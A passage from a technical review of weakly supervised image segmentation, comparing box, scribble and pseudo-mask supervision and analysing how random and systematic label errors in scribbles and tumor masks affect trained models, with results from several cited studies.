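Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that flaws in the human reference masks explain part of the excess. They show training images where the pseudo-masks include thin structures that the human masks omit or outline coarsely. This could raise the student's score only if the validation masks don't have the same flaws, since otherwise a student would gain by copying them. Such a difference is plausible for VOC because the validation masks come from the original dataset, while all but 1,464 of the 10,582 training images,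 with their masks, come from a later extension.

SAM's pretraining on correct masks is another likely cause, as with TAG, the tag-trained model that beat full supervision. A fairer test of the labels would also use SAM with the fully supervised student.

### Imperfect constraints

The experiments weight all formulas equally, as if all were correct, but some are only approximately true because a superpixel can cross the edge of an object. An appendix on imperfect constraints compares α, the probability of the true mask given that the formula holds, with β, its probability given that the formula fails. Training a model to satisfy the formula makes the true mask more likely if α is larger than β and less likely if it is smaller.

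For formulas that may be wrong, the appendix suggests estimating α and β on a small set of images with correct masks. A trainer could then rely less on formulas that are often wrong. This is sensible for a rule about colors or shapes, because a person can draw the correct masks. It doesn't help when the only available labeler can't judge the answer, because nobody can then supply those masks.

### Retinal images and prior knowledge

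SAM does so well on VOC that the labels can improve the results only slightly. Colamonaco and colleagues also tested their method on REFUGE2, a set of 1,200 retinal photographs, where the pretrained model is much weaker. The task is to outline the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the optic cup, a smaller region within it. They used MedSAM, a version of SAM adapted to medical images. The table gives Dice scores in percent.

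| Further training of MedSAM | Disc | Cup | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, box prompts only | 78.1 | 17.3 | 47.7 |
| Its own masks as labels | – | – | 49.1 |
| Boxes and points, no formulas | 71.1 | 85.5 | 78.3 |
| Boxes and points, with formulas | 89.4 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Correct masks | 94.6 | 82.8 | 88.7 |

The point labels are three random pixels each from the disc, the cup and the background of every image. Training on these nine correct pixels per image, with boxes as prompts, raised the mean by about 31 points, compared with 1.4 for training on MedSAM's own masks, which are complete but often wrong. Correctness mattered more than granularity here, although a model's own masks are an especially poor source of new information.

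The formulas added another 9 points, almost all on the disc. The resulting mean is close to the score with correct masks, but only because a better result on the cup offsets a worse one on the disc.

One of the formulas uses the medical knowledge that the disc and cup are roughly elliptical. It forbids object pixels in the corners of a box, outside the ellipse that fits inside it. Without this formula, mIoU on the training set fell from 77.9 to 32.5. The drop is surprisingly large, because a perfect ellipse covers π/4, or about 79%, of its tight box, so a model that filled the boxes should score far above 32.5. Training with only the other formulas seems to have produced masks worse than filled boxes.

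With the rule, a box determines much more of the mask. If an object is an upright ellipse, only one outline fits a given tight box, so the box's four numbers determine the whole outline. The label is still coarse, but the developers could supply most of the missing information because they knew what a disc looks like. Someone who didn't would have no reason to choose an ellipse over any other shape.

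### Correct masks from pretraining and validation

Developers of box-trained models also use correct masks more directly, most obviously in pretraining. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training...* that SAM was trained on more than a billion masks from 11 million images, and MedSAM on more than a million medical images with masks. Colamonaco and colleagues likewise started their Mask2Former student from a network already trained with masks for instance segmentation on COCO, whose classes include all 20 in VOC.

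Much smaller sets of additional images can also help. *Weakly-Supervised Instance Segmentation via Class-Agnostic Learning with Salient Images* (Wang, 2021) combined boxes with 7,991 images that each show a prominent object, and matched full supervision on VOC. *Box-supervised Instance Segmentation with Level Set Evolution* (2022) marks this method in its comparison table because it used more than boxes.

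Pretraining is a legitimate way to reduce labeling work. A developer can use SAM to outline objects that nobody has outlined before, including some with edges that are hard to trace by hand. But in these pipelines SAM needs a correct box to locate the object, and MedSAM's score of 17.3 on the cup shows that even a correct box may not be enough when the pretrained model doesn't suit the images.

Developers also use correct masks to choose settings. Dai and colleagues chose theirs using 100 VOC validation images. Tian and colleagues used the COCO validation masks to check how often pixels of similar color share a label. Colamonaco and colleagues kept the version of each student with the highest mIoU on held-out images, presumably measured against correct masks. None of these masks appears in the training loss, but they all affect which model the paper reports.

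Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, measured how much this can matter in a simpler task, where a model learns from tags and then has to locate the one object in an image. They first proved that the task can be impossible with tags alone. If water predicts the tag "duck" better than a duck's feet do, no cut-off on those predictions keeps the feet and excludes the water. The rails under a train pose the same problem. They argued that earlier researchers had got around this problem by tuning their methods with location labels, in some cases on the test set itself.

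To compare six methods fairly, Choe and colleagues gave each one the same 5 to 10 images per class with correct boxes or masks. They used these images only to choose settings, trying 30 random combinations for each method, network and dataset. Class activation maps, the oldest method, averaged 63.8 over three datasets, and the best newer method averaged 64.0. Previously published gains were much larger, for example from 49.4 to 62.3 on a dataset of bird photographs, but they were measured with a different score.

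They then trained a simple model only on the small set, whose labels researchers had treated as a minor aid to tuning. This worked better than training on all the tagged images. The model averaged 75.7. It reached 92.0 on the bird photographs, compared with 70.8 for the best tag-trained method, but led by only 2.5 points on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes.

Settings also made a large difference to the tag-trained models. On the bird photographs, about two thirds of the random settings gave worse results than a baseline that ignores the image and always guesses the center. A developer with no correct locations to check against would have had trouble telling the bad settings from the good ones. Accuracy on the tags is a poor substitute, since *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), a longer version of the study, found that it was only loosely related to accuracy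 in locating objects.

Choe and colleagues expect the same problem in weakly supervised segmentation. It is probably milder with boxes than with tags, because a box already excludes most of the background. For example, raising BoxInst's color threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 changed AP by only 0.1. The one setting that failed badly produced masks that filled whole boxes. A developer could notice this by looking at a few images, but only if they knew what the object looks like.

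Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, accept much of this criticism but object to the remedy. They argue that someone who has only tags has no correct boxes for validation either. Choe and colleagues' ImageNet set required boxes on 10,000 images. But choosing models by their accuracy on tags made localization considerably worse. In one example, localization peaked early in training and then declined while the classifier was still improving.

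They instead generated validation boxes automatically, trying Selective Search (which groups similar regions and needs no training), CLIP, and a network trained on boxes from other data. A classifier and the image's tag then helped choose among the proposed boxes. The resulting boxes were noisy, but models selected with them located objects about as well as models selected with correct boxes.

This is evidence that a flawed labeler can be good enough for choosing between models. Ranking models is easier than training one, because random errors in the boxes affect all the candidates similarly and don't necessarily change their order. A systematic error could still favor the wrong model. For example, generated boxes that always included the water around a duck would favor models that do the same. Murtaza and colleagues could rule out a serious problem of this kind on their two datasets because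 they had correct boxes to compare with.

### Boxes computed from correct masks

Some researchers compute their boxes from correct masks, as Dai and colleagues did for COCO. REFUGE2 comes only with masks, so Colamonaco and colleagues made each box from a region's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost pixels, and sampled their points from inside the true regions. Deriving coarse labels from masks takes little effort and allows a direct comparison between coarse and full labels on the same images.

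However, the experiment starts with correct outlines from a competent labeler, and the researchers then discard some of the detail. It therefore measures the loss from coarser labels while competence stays at its maximum, and cannot measure the loss from a labeler who would have outlined something else.

Computing a box from a wrong mask usually doesn't correct the label. In the nine-pixel example, the less competent labeler marked only the middle row of a plus. The tight box around that mask is one row high and three columns wide. Each of its columns must contain an object pixel, so the only compatible mask is the same wrong row. The box is therefore as specific and as wrong as the mask. In this case, the trainer would have to reduce the label to the tag "object present" to make it true.

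When Colamonaco and colleagues test the adjusted MedSAM, they imitate human imprecision by shifting each box at random until it overlaps the target region by only 75%. This is a fair imitation of a hurried labeler who knows where the optic disc is, but not of one who mistakes another bright patch for the disc. That labeler might draw a box that fits the patch tightly but doesn't overlap the disc at all.

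## Scribbles shortened and scribbles mislabeled

A scribble gives the class of only the pixels under the stroke, while a box rules out everything outside it. Boettcher, Hoyer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Scribbles for All* that the hand-drawn VOC scribbles from *ScribbleSup* cover about 2% of the pixels. A model has to infer the classes of the rest, mostly by spreading each stroke's class to similar pixels nearby, and it spreads a wrong class just as readily as a correct one.

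### From strokes to masks

*ScribbleSup* splits each image into superpixels and looks for the assignment of classes to superpixels with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for giving two adjacent superpixels different classes is higher if they look alike, and the penalty for giving a superpixel any class is higher if the current model gives that class a low probability. A superpixel under a stroke must take the stroke's class, and the others can take any class marked in the image. The model then trains on the resulting mask, and the two steps alternate for about three rounds.

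Training on scribbles this way reached 63.1 mIoU on the VOC validation set, compared with 68.5 for full supervision. Turning the scribbles into masks only once, with existing tools that use color and position, reached 53.8 at best. As the model learns what the classes look like, it can correct masks that follow color alone.

Later methods often combine the two steps in one loss. Its usual form, as Zhang and Boykov (2025) describe it in *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation*, has cross-entropy on the marked pixels, a penalty when neighboring pixels get different classes, and a term that favors confident predictions. *Tree Energy Loss* (TEL), by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022), has two terms:

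```
loss = L_marked + 0.4 · L_tree

L_marked = average over marked pixels of     −log P_i(class of the stroke)
L_tree   = average over unmarked pixels of   |P_i − Q_i|
```

Here P_i stands for the model's class probabilities at pixel i. Q_i is an average of the predictions across the image, in which pixels similar to pixel i count for more. Training computes Q_i as follows:

1. Link every pixel to its neighbors above, below, left and right. The cost of a link is the squared difference in color.
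2. Remove the most expensive links, as long as all pixels stay connected. This leaves a minimum spanning tree, which has exactly one path between any two pixels.
3. Add up the costs along the path from pixel i to pixel j to get a distance D_ij, and give pixel j the weight exp(−D_ij / σ), where σ is 0.02 for VOC.
4. Average the predictions with these weights. Then average the result again with a second tree, built from the model's internal features instead of colors.

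For example, three pixels in a row might have brightness 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first lies under a stroke marked "cat", and the model gives it a 90% chance of being cat. It gives the other two 50%. The squared brightness difference between the first two pixels is 0.05² = 0.0025, so they have a weight of exp(−0.125) = 0.88 for each other. Between the second and third it is 0.1225, which gives a weight of only 0.002. After the color step, the target for the second pixel is (0.88 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.88, or about 69%, so training moves it toward "cat", while the target for the third stays at 50%. If the annotator had marked the stroke "sofa", the same arithmetic would move the second pixel toward "sofa".

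Liang and colleagues' model scored 68.8 on VOC when trained with cross-entropy on the marked pixels alone. Adding the color tree raised the score to 76.3, and using both trees raised it to 77.1, compared with 80.2 for full supervision. Zhang and Boykov report that their version can outperform full supervision with the same segmentation model.

But VOC is a fairly easy test. Boettcher and colleagues point out that most of its images contain one object class and background, and scoring usually ignores the pixels along object edges. On Cityscapes, Liang and colleagues erased the labels in correct masks from the edges inward. TEL scored 80.2 with complete masks, 71.5 with half of the labeled pixels left, and 64.8 with a tenth left. Gotkowski, Maier-Hein and Isensee (2024) found a related problem in 3D medical images. Researchers had tested most scribble methods only on heart scans, and the methods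 did not carry over well to other tasks.

These methods also assume that the strokes are right. *ScribbleSup* puts an infinite penalty on giving a superpixel a different class from the stroke on it. Zhang and Boykov likewise require the pseudo-label under a stroke to equal the stroke's class. If an annotator marks a cat as a sofa, both methods keep the sofa label under the stroke, whatever the image shows.

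### Damaging the same scribbles in different ways

*ScribbleSup* included an early test of poorer scribbles. Cutting every stroke to half its length lowered the score from 63.1 to 58.5, and reducing strokes to single spots lowered it to 51.6. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared shortening with other kinds of damage in *What Breaks Scribble-Supervised Segmentation?*. They started from the same hand-drawn VOC scribbles, damaged them, trained TEL on the result and scored the model against correct validation masks. Their four main operators each change one property of the strokes:

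- Class corruption gives some strokes a wrong class but leaves them in place.
- Spatial offset moves strokes but keeps their class.
- Directional perturbation rotates strokes away from the long axis of the object.
- Stroke-length reduction trims strokes from their ends.

Each operator has nine levels, from a ratio of 0.9 (mild) to 0.1 (severe). For shortening, the ratio is the share of the scribble area that should remain. For class corruption, it is roughly the share that should keep a correct class. For the other two operators, it refers to a score for how well the strokes match the object's position or direction. The table gives the mean mIoU over five training runs.

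| Damage | None | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes | 70.08 | 65.04 | 7.96 | 1.46 |
| Displaced strokes | 70.08 | 64.03 | 46.03 | 35.57 |
| Rotated strokes | 70.08 | 59.66 | 54.94 | 52.20 |
| Shortened strokes | 70.08 | 69.83 | 68.77 | 63.24 |

Two other operators, which removed scattered parts of strokes or cut strokes into pieces, changed the score by less than one point at every level, though Wu and colleagues ran these only once. TEL seems to depend more on a few correct marks spread over the object than on long strokes.

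Shortening scribbles and changing their classes make it possible to vary granularity and correctness almost independently. Shortening a stroke leaves the class of its remaining pixels unchanged, while relabeling it changes the class without moving or shortening the stroke. In the earlier nine-pixel example, the scribble marked the center as object and one corner as background, which allowed 128 masks, including the true plus. Erasing the center mark raises the number to 256, still including the plus. Changing the center mark to background leaves the number at 128 but excludes the plus.

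Wu and colleagues warn that the same ratio does not mean the same severity for different operators. At 0.9, rotation did more harm than wrong classes, but at 0.5 it did far less. The share of the original scribble area that an operator altered is a better basis for comparison. At a ratio of 0.1, class corruption altered 92% of that area and lowered the score by 68.6 points, while shortening altered 87% and lowered it by 6.8. The two changes still differ in how much information they remove, because shortening only deletes correct labels, while class corruption also adds false ones.

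The results at 0.9 are more useful than the dramatic ones at 0.1, because a labeler who mislabels a tenth of the strokes is more plausible than one who mislabels nearly all of them. At 0.9, wrong classes lowered performance by 5.0 points, while shortening lowered it by less than the variation between runs.

### Other scribbles, networks and training methods

Wu and colleagues repeated parts of the study on two other datasets, S4Pascal and S4Cityscapes, and with a different network for TEL, SegFormer-B4. Both datasets are by Boettcher and colleagues, whose algorithm draws strokes from correct masks. It shrinks each object's mask, fits a randomly varied curve along its longest direction and rejects any curve that leaves the object.

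The other two training methods spread labels differently. In dynamic teacher switching (DTS), the student learns from the confident predictions of slowly updated copies of itself. Prototype-based feature augmentation (PFA) collects typical features of each class from the marked pixels. The table shows mean scores over three to five runs at a ratio of 0.1.

| Setting | No damage | Wrong classes | Displaced | Rotated | Shortened |
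|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEL, hand-drawn VOC scribbles | 70.08 | 1.46 | 35.57 | 52.20 | 63.24 |
| TEL, S4Pascal | 75.76 | 1.46 | 52.06 | 64.29 | 68.79 |
| TEL with SegFormer-B4, VOC | 73.75 | 3.87 | 38.90 | 56.10 | 65.95 |
| DTS, VOC | 55.73 | 5.91 | 32.70 | 44.29 | 41.22 |
| PFA, VOC | 78.32 | 4.46 | 39.94 | 58.83 | 73.25 |

Wrong classes lowered the score most in every setting, and displaced strokes came second. Shortening could also lower it substantially. With DTS, shortening reduced the score by 14.5 points, more than rotation did. In a single run on S4Cityscapes, where many objects are thin or small, it reduced the score by about 22% relative to undamaged scribbles, compared with 60% for displacement and 98% for wrong classes.

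Wu and colleagues found the same pattern where they repeated the mild levels. At 0.9, wrong classes lowered the score by 6.3 points on S4Pascal and 12.3 points with DTS, while shortening lowered it by less than one point in both cases. How well a model handles missing marks is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles false ones, at least false ones of this kind.

### The collapse under wrong classes

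The fall to 7.96 at a ratio of 0.5 is hard to explain, because about half of the scribble area should still have had a correct class. The explanation depends on how the operator picks the wrong class, and the paper says only that the new class comes from the dataset's valid classes. Two simple rules would have very different effects:

- If the operator picks at random from the other 20 VOC classes, each wrong class gets only about 2.5% of the labels on a given kind of object. The correct class is then 20 times as common as any wrong one, and a model that learns the most common label should still do well.
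- If the operator always replaces a class with the same other class, such as "dog" with "horse", the correct and wrong labels are equally common at 0.5. Below that, the wrong ones are in the majority, and a model could outline dogs well but call them horses.

The second rule would explain very low scores at small ratios. At a ratio of 0.1, TEL scored 1.46, whereas marking every pixel as background would score about 3.5, because background covers roughly three quarters of VOC's pixels. But a fixed replacement wouldn't explain the shape of the curve. Wu and colleagues report that the average score over the five runs falls sharply, recovers somewhat at an intermediate level and then falls again.

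They suggest that when the scribbles become very unreliable, the model may rely more on image features and on TEL's bias toward smooth regions. They note that the loss became less stable under heavy corruption, but say this doesn't settle the question.

Another possible cause is that the operator relabels whole strokes, and most images have only a few. The hand-drawn scribbles have a median of two separate object strokes per image, and the operator came within 0.05 of its target ratio in only about half of the images. Suppose a background stroke covers 60% of an image's scribble area and an object stroke covers 40%. The operator relabels the object to reach a ratio of 0.6, but to reach 0.4 it relabels the background and leaves the object correct. A lower ratio would change which content is mislabeled as well as how much, and the score could rise for some classes while it fell for others.

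The training method may also magnify the damage. Liang and colleagues tried a simple form of self-training on undamaged scribbles, in which the model's predictions became labels whenever their confidence passed a threshold. Training on the scribbles alone gave a score of 68.8. Self-training gave about 7 at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, and 70.2 at a threshold of 0.9. A score near 7 can therefore come from a model reinforcing its own mistakes, even when the scribbles are undamaged. Both TEL and DTS train partly on the model's own predictions, and DTS also collapsed at 0.5, to 9.95. Training on the same corrupted scribbles with cross-entropy on the marked pixels alone would help separate this effect from that of the labels.

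For these reasons, the scores at 0.5 and 0.1 are weak evidence of how much false information a segmentation model can tolerate in general. These problems affect the losses at 0.9 less, because the score had not yet collapsed.

### Artificial errors and human ones

The operator selects strokes to reach a target share of the area, regardless of how hard the objects are to recognize, so it can relabel a clear photograph of a bus as readily as a blurry one. Human errors are less evenly spread. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, which introduced the CIFAR-N datasets, collected labels from online workers for two standard sets of small images and found that the errors depended on the individual image as well as its class.

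Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) imitate such errors in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They distort the inputs and have a varied pool of models label them, so the mistakes come from the difficulty of the distorted example. A similar test for scribbles could have annotators draw on blurred photographs, then train a model on the sharp originals with those scribbles as labels.

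Errors of this kind could do less damage than Wu and colleagues' relabeling, because someone who confuses cows with horses still marks buses correctly, so most classes would be unaffected. But they could also do more damage, because the confusion would be systematic and the model could learn it as if it were part of the task.

Displaced strokes have the right class in the wrong place, so they are closer to the errors of a labeler who cannot see where the object is. On the hand-drawn scribbles, TEL kept about half of its original score at the strongest level of displacement, and on S4Pascal it kept more than two thirds. But Wu and colleagues used the correct mask to decide how far to move each stroke. A labeler who mistakes healthy tissue for a tumor does so because of how the tissue looks, so the error has a visual pattern that the model can learn.

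### Errors in the original scribbles

The undamaged scribbles in these experiments already contained errors. Before damaging them, Wu and colleagues compared the hand-drawn scribbles on 12,031 VOC images with the reference masks. An automatic screen flagged these disagreements:

| Disagreement with the reference mask | Images flagged | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Object stroke on background | 7,272 | 60.44% |
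| Stroke in a doubtful position | 1,831 | 15.22% |
| Disagreement about the object class | 1,556 | 12.93% |
| Background stroke on an object | 1,328 | 11.04% |
| Class missing from the reference mask | 15 | 0.12% |

The figure in the first row is high partly because a single pixel is enough to flag an image. Only 2.955% of the eligible scribble pixels were labeled as an object where the reference has background. Bearman and colleagues' figure for their own workers' scribbles is higher, at 6.3%, but it covers marks on any wrong class.

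The last row shows that at most 15 images have a scribble for a class that the reference mask doesn't contain, as would happen if an annotator mistook the only sheep in a photograph for a cow. Most of the 1,556 class disagreements are therefore probably strokes that run onto a neighboring object, such as a stroke for a rider that crosses the bicycle, and these are errors of care or precision more than of recognition.

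None of these figures is an error rate. One image can appear in several rows, and Wu and colleagues looked at no more than 50 flagged images per row, as a check on the screen rather than an estimate of its accuracy. Some of the disagreements may come from flaws in the reference masks. Boettcher and colleagues also note that the annotators seem to have had no clear rule for the zones along object edges that VOC excludes from scoring.

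S4Pascal gives a rough idea of how much the annotators' errors matter, because it uses the same photographs but its strokes never cross the edge of an object in the reference mask. TEL scored 75.76 with these strokes and 70.08 with the hand-drawn ones. The 5.7-point difference probably overestimates the effect of errors, since S4Pascal also has more strokes per image, 5.11 compared with 3.89. Boettcher and colleagues compared the two sets with several training methods and found similar scores for both.

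Correct coarse labels can also differ in how useful they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inherent Class Label*, describe differences in how annotators like to draw as one of the two main difficulties of training on scribbles. *BREPS* (2026) collected thousands of boxes from users, gave them to models like SAM, and found a similar effect. For the same object and model, mask quality varied substantially from user to user.

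"Coarse but correct" slightly idealizes the VOC scribbles, but few of the marked pixels seem to be wrong, and models trained on them perform fairly close to fully supervised ones. This is partly because the annotators were labeling familiar things, such as dogs and buses, and could draw wherever they felt sure. Someone who has to trace the whole edge of a tumor is labeling something less familiar and must also mark the parts of the edge they are unsure about.

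## Tumor outlines with random and systematic errors

Random errors in tumor outlines, such as those caused by a slip of the hand, are unpredictable from the image. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of image content, as when a labeler always leaves out the faint tissue around a tumor.

### Damaged brain tumor masks

An earlier study, *Label noise in segmentation networks* (Vorontsov and Kadoury, 2021), compared random and systematic errors in tumor outlines on brain MRI. The data consisted of 7,729 image slices with a tumor and 8,475 without. Vorontsov and Kadoury damaged the training masks in several ways and trained four models on them. One learned only from images with masks. The other three also learned from images without masks: one by reconstructing the image, one by matching the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, and one, called GenSeg, by turning slices with tumors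 into healthy-looking ones and back.

The table gives the drop in Dice score relative to the same model trained on correct masks.

| Damage to the training masks | Level | Drop in Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Random warping of the outline | 2 pixels (standard deviation) | none measurable |
| Random warping of the outline | 20 pixels | 4–6% |
| Whole mask shifted the same way | 5 pixels | about 10% |
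| Whole mask shifted the same way | 30 pixels | 27% (GenSeg), about 53% (others) |
| Left half of every tumor removed | – | 5–8% |
| Random rectangle removed, sides 50–100% of the tumor's box | – | less than for the left half |
| Random rectangle removed, sides 0–100% of the tumor's box | – | none |

Vorontsov and Kadoury call an error biased when it changes the masks consistently, which is roughly what "systematic" means here. They conclude that the models are at least fairly robust to unbiased errors but sensitive to biased ones.

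Shifting the masks lowered Dice scores about as much as one would expect if the models had learned the shift completely. For a round tumor 64 pixels across, a 5-pixel shift lowers the Dice score by 10%, as in the experiment. A 30-pixel shift should lower it by 57%, and three of the four models lost about 53%. GenSeg probably lost less because it also learned where tumors are from its image translation task, which doesn't use the masks.

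The experiment generated a new warp or rectangle each time a mask was used in training, which gave the random errors an advantage over real ones. The model trained on many versions of the same outline, whereas a human annotator normally draws only one, and its errors stay the same throughout training.

In a further test, Vorontsov and Kadoury did use fixed errors, assigning a share of the masks to the wrong images before training. This lowered the Dice score far more than discarding the same share of the data. They count this as a biased error, but by the definition above it is random, because nobody could predict another patient's mask from the image. Random errors can evidently harm segmentation seriously if they are large and the model sees only one version of each mask.

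### Why random errors can average out

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, explains most of the difference. Take all pixels that look the same to the student, and let m be the share of them that the labels mark as tumor. If the student gives these pixels a tumor probability of p, its average loss is

```
loss(p) = −m · log p − (1 − m) · log(1 − p)
```

The expected loss is smallest when p = m. A flexible student with enough data therefore learns the probability that a pixel is labeled tumor, which may differ from the probability that it is tumor. Thresholding the learned probability at one half then gives each kind of pixel its most common label.

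Suppose each label flips with probability e, whatever the image shows. Then m is 1 − e for tumor pixels and e for healthy ones. With e = 0.3, the student learns 0.7 for tumor and 0.3 for healthy tissue, and a cut-off at 0.5 recovers the true mask exactly. If the tumor covers 10% of the image, the flipped masks have a Dice score of only 0.32, so the student is far more accurate than its labels. The improvement comes from averaging many labels for the same kind of pixel. The majority of 11 such labels is wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 0.001% of the time.

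Errors on neighboring pixels need not be independent, because only the share m matters for each kind of pixel. When they occur together, as when a whole outline is off, averaging just takes more images. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (Nordström, Hult and Maki, 2023) studies random deformations with no preferred direction and shows that the average of the deformed masks is a blurred copy of the true one. Along a fairly straight edge, the blurred values cross one half at the true edge, so the cut-off restores it. But a small tumor can vanish if its radius is less than about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the displacement, because the random outlines then miss even its center more than half the time.

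Now suppose the labeler marks most lesions correctly but leaves out one visible type in 90% of cases. For that type, m is 0.1, so the student marks it as healthy. A hundred such lesions produce about 10 marks and ten thousand about 1,000, so more data only brings the estimate closer to 0.1. If the labeler always leaves the type out, m is 0 and the labels for every new image repeat the omission. This error may barely lower the overall score. If the type makes up 5% of the tumor area and the student gets everything else right, the student's Dice score is still 0.97.

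With an omission rate of 90%, the lesions still have an m of 0.1, whereas healthy tissue has an m near 0. A trainer who lowered the cut-off to 0.05 would therefore find the missing lesions. However, if a labeler wrongly marks 10% of harmless cysts, those cysts also have an m of 0.1, and the lower cut-off would label every cyst as a tumor. To choose the right cut-off, the trainer has to know which mistake the labeler makes.

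The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- There are enough images for the averages to settle.
- Random errors affect fewer than half of the labels for each kind of pixel.
- The student is flexible enough to tell apart any tissues that the labeler treats differently.
- The student doesn't memorize individual masks, as Liu and colleagues' student did late in training.

### When the student cannot fit the error

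A student that can't distinguish the omitted type from other lesions learns one probability for all of them. If the type makes up 20% of lesions, and the labeler marks all other lesions but only 10% of this type, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The student then marks every lesion, including those the labeler missed. If the type makes up 60% of lesions, the probability is 0.46 and the student marks none. A less flexible student therefore corrects the labeler only if most labels are correct among the cases it can't tell apart.

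Something similar may have happened when Vorontsov and Kadoury removed the left half of every tumor outline. A model that learned this error perfectly would outline only the right halves, for a Dice score of 2/3 and a loss of 33%. The models lost only 5–8%, which surprised Vorontsov and Kadoury. To reproduce the error, a model has to locate the middle of each tumor, which is difficult because the left half looks much like the right. A model that couldn't locate it would learn an m of about 0.5 for the whole tumor.

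With cross-entropy, an m of 0.5 is exactly at the cut-off. But Vorontsov and Kadoury trained with soft Dice, a loss based on the Dice score. Nordström and colleagues show that the best solution under soft Dice marks every pixel whose m exceeds half the highest achievable Dice score. Here that score is 2/3, so the cut-off is 1/3 and the model marks the whole tumor.

The lower cut-off can also do harm. In the earlier example with 30% flipped labels and a tumor covering 10% of the image, the highest achievable score is 0.51, which gives a cut-off of about 0.25. Healthy pixels have an m of 0.3, so marking the entire image as tumor is optimal under soft Dice. Vorontsov and Kadoury didn't test independent flips but suggest them for future work. If the student can learn a constant shift, m is 0 or 1 everywhere, so the two losses have the same solution.

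Small datasets are another limit. In *Brain Metastasis Segmentation Network Trained with Robustness to Annotations*, Yi, Grøvik and colleagues (2020) trained a model on MRI scans of 100 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. They deleted half of the lesions from the training masks, at random or starting with the smallest. With a standard loss, the highest share of lesions the model could find fell from 80% to 8% after random deletion and to 14% after deletion by size.

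The random case contradicts the simple derivation. Half of the lesions still had labels, and the loss gave lesion pixels triple weight, which should have raised the learned probability to 0.75. Yi and colleagues suggest that deletion by size did slightly less harm because it left the labels of large lesions consistent. With so few patients, conflicting labels may not average out well enough.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

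Newer work mostly supports the distinction, but shows that the share of affected masks matters as much as the type of error. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) damaged masks for 500 ultrasound images of the heart. Their random errors could affect any of three heart structures, while their systematic errors always affected the same structure or always shrank the outlines. A standard network trained with cross-entropy did worse with systematic errors than with random ones, but still performed well until systematic errors affected about half of the masks. This fits the derivation, because the images with damaged masks were a random subset. Nothing in an image showed whether its mask was wrong, so the network learned the correct labels as long as they were in the majority.

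Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, used face photographs to tie the errors to a visible trait. They kept the men's masks correct and shrank a share of the women's. The table shows how often the model confidently disagreed with the women's correct masks, relative to the size of the marked region. It also shows how many points lower the intersection over union was for women than for men, measured first against the damaged labels and then against correct ones.

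| Women's masks shrunk | Disagreement with correct masks | Gap, damaged labels | Gap, correct masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 2.7% | 6.0 | – |
| 50% | 7.0% | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 15.4% | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 18.4% | 2.6 | 21.0 |

Shrinking a quarter of the masks barely changed the predictions. Most of the damage appeared as the share of shrunken masks rose from 25% to 75%, around the point where the wrong outlines become the majority. Someone with only the damaged labels would mistake the worst cases for good ones. At 100%, the model reproduces the shrunken outlines so well that its gap appears to be only 2.6 points.

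Errors from a real labeling process can be milder than these. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used breast MRI with two sets of tumor masks, one by radiologists and one by an existing segmentation model that did worse on younger patients. Training on the model's masks instead of the radiologists' lowered the average Dice score from 0.745 to 0.713. This average hides much of the harm to younger patients, who had the worst labels, because the gap between the oldest and youngest groups widened by 66%, from 0.040 to 0.066.

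### What correction needs

Some methods try to correct labels with the student's own predictions. Islam and colleagues flagged masks that caused unusually variable training signals and replaced them with the model's average prediction over five rounds of training. When 12.5% of the masks had systematically shrunken outlines, the replacements raised those masks' Dice score from 0.52 to 0.87. When half of the masks were shrunken, the score reached only 0.54, because the model had learned the error too.

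Knowing the direction of label errors can improve training. Yi and colleagues assumed that their labelers missed lesions but rarely invented them. For pixels labeled as healthy, their loss therefore relies partly on the model's current decision instead of the label. This brought the share of lesions found back to 78% when lesions were deleted from the labels at random and 71% when the smallest lesions were deleted, compared with the original 80%. In the second case, the model still missed every lesion under 4.8 mm across.

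Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations*, model the errors of a labeler who traces boundaries. Their process starts from the true mask and either expands or shrinks it at each step. Each boundary pixel changes label with a fixed probability, which keeps errors close together. Finally, the process flips a few random pixels elsewhere. If expansion and shrinkage are equally likely, the errors tend to cancel. Otherwise the average outline is too large or too small, and a network trained on the masks learns the wrong size.

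Yao and colleagues argue that removing such a bias without any correct reference is almost impossible, so they require a small validation set with correct masks. The basic version of their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the flawed masks.
2. Apply it to the validation images. For each pixel, compare its distance from the predicted boundary with its distance from the correct one, counting distances inside the object as negative.
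3. Average these differences to estimate the bias. If the predicted outlines are 3 pixels too small all the way around, the average is 3.
4. Move the predicted boundaries on the training images outward by that amount, and retrain on the corrected masks.

The practical version moves the boundary further where the network is less confident. On 3D brain tumor scans, it reached a Dice score of 77.8 with expanded masks, compared with 70.7 for the best alternative. With shrunken masks, the scores were 72.7 and 71.7. With an even mix of expansion and shrinkage, it scored 72.9, below the best alternative's 75.0. The alternatives also used the correct validation masks as extra training data.

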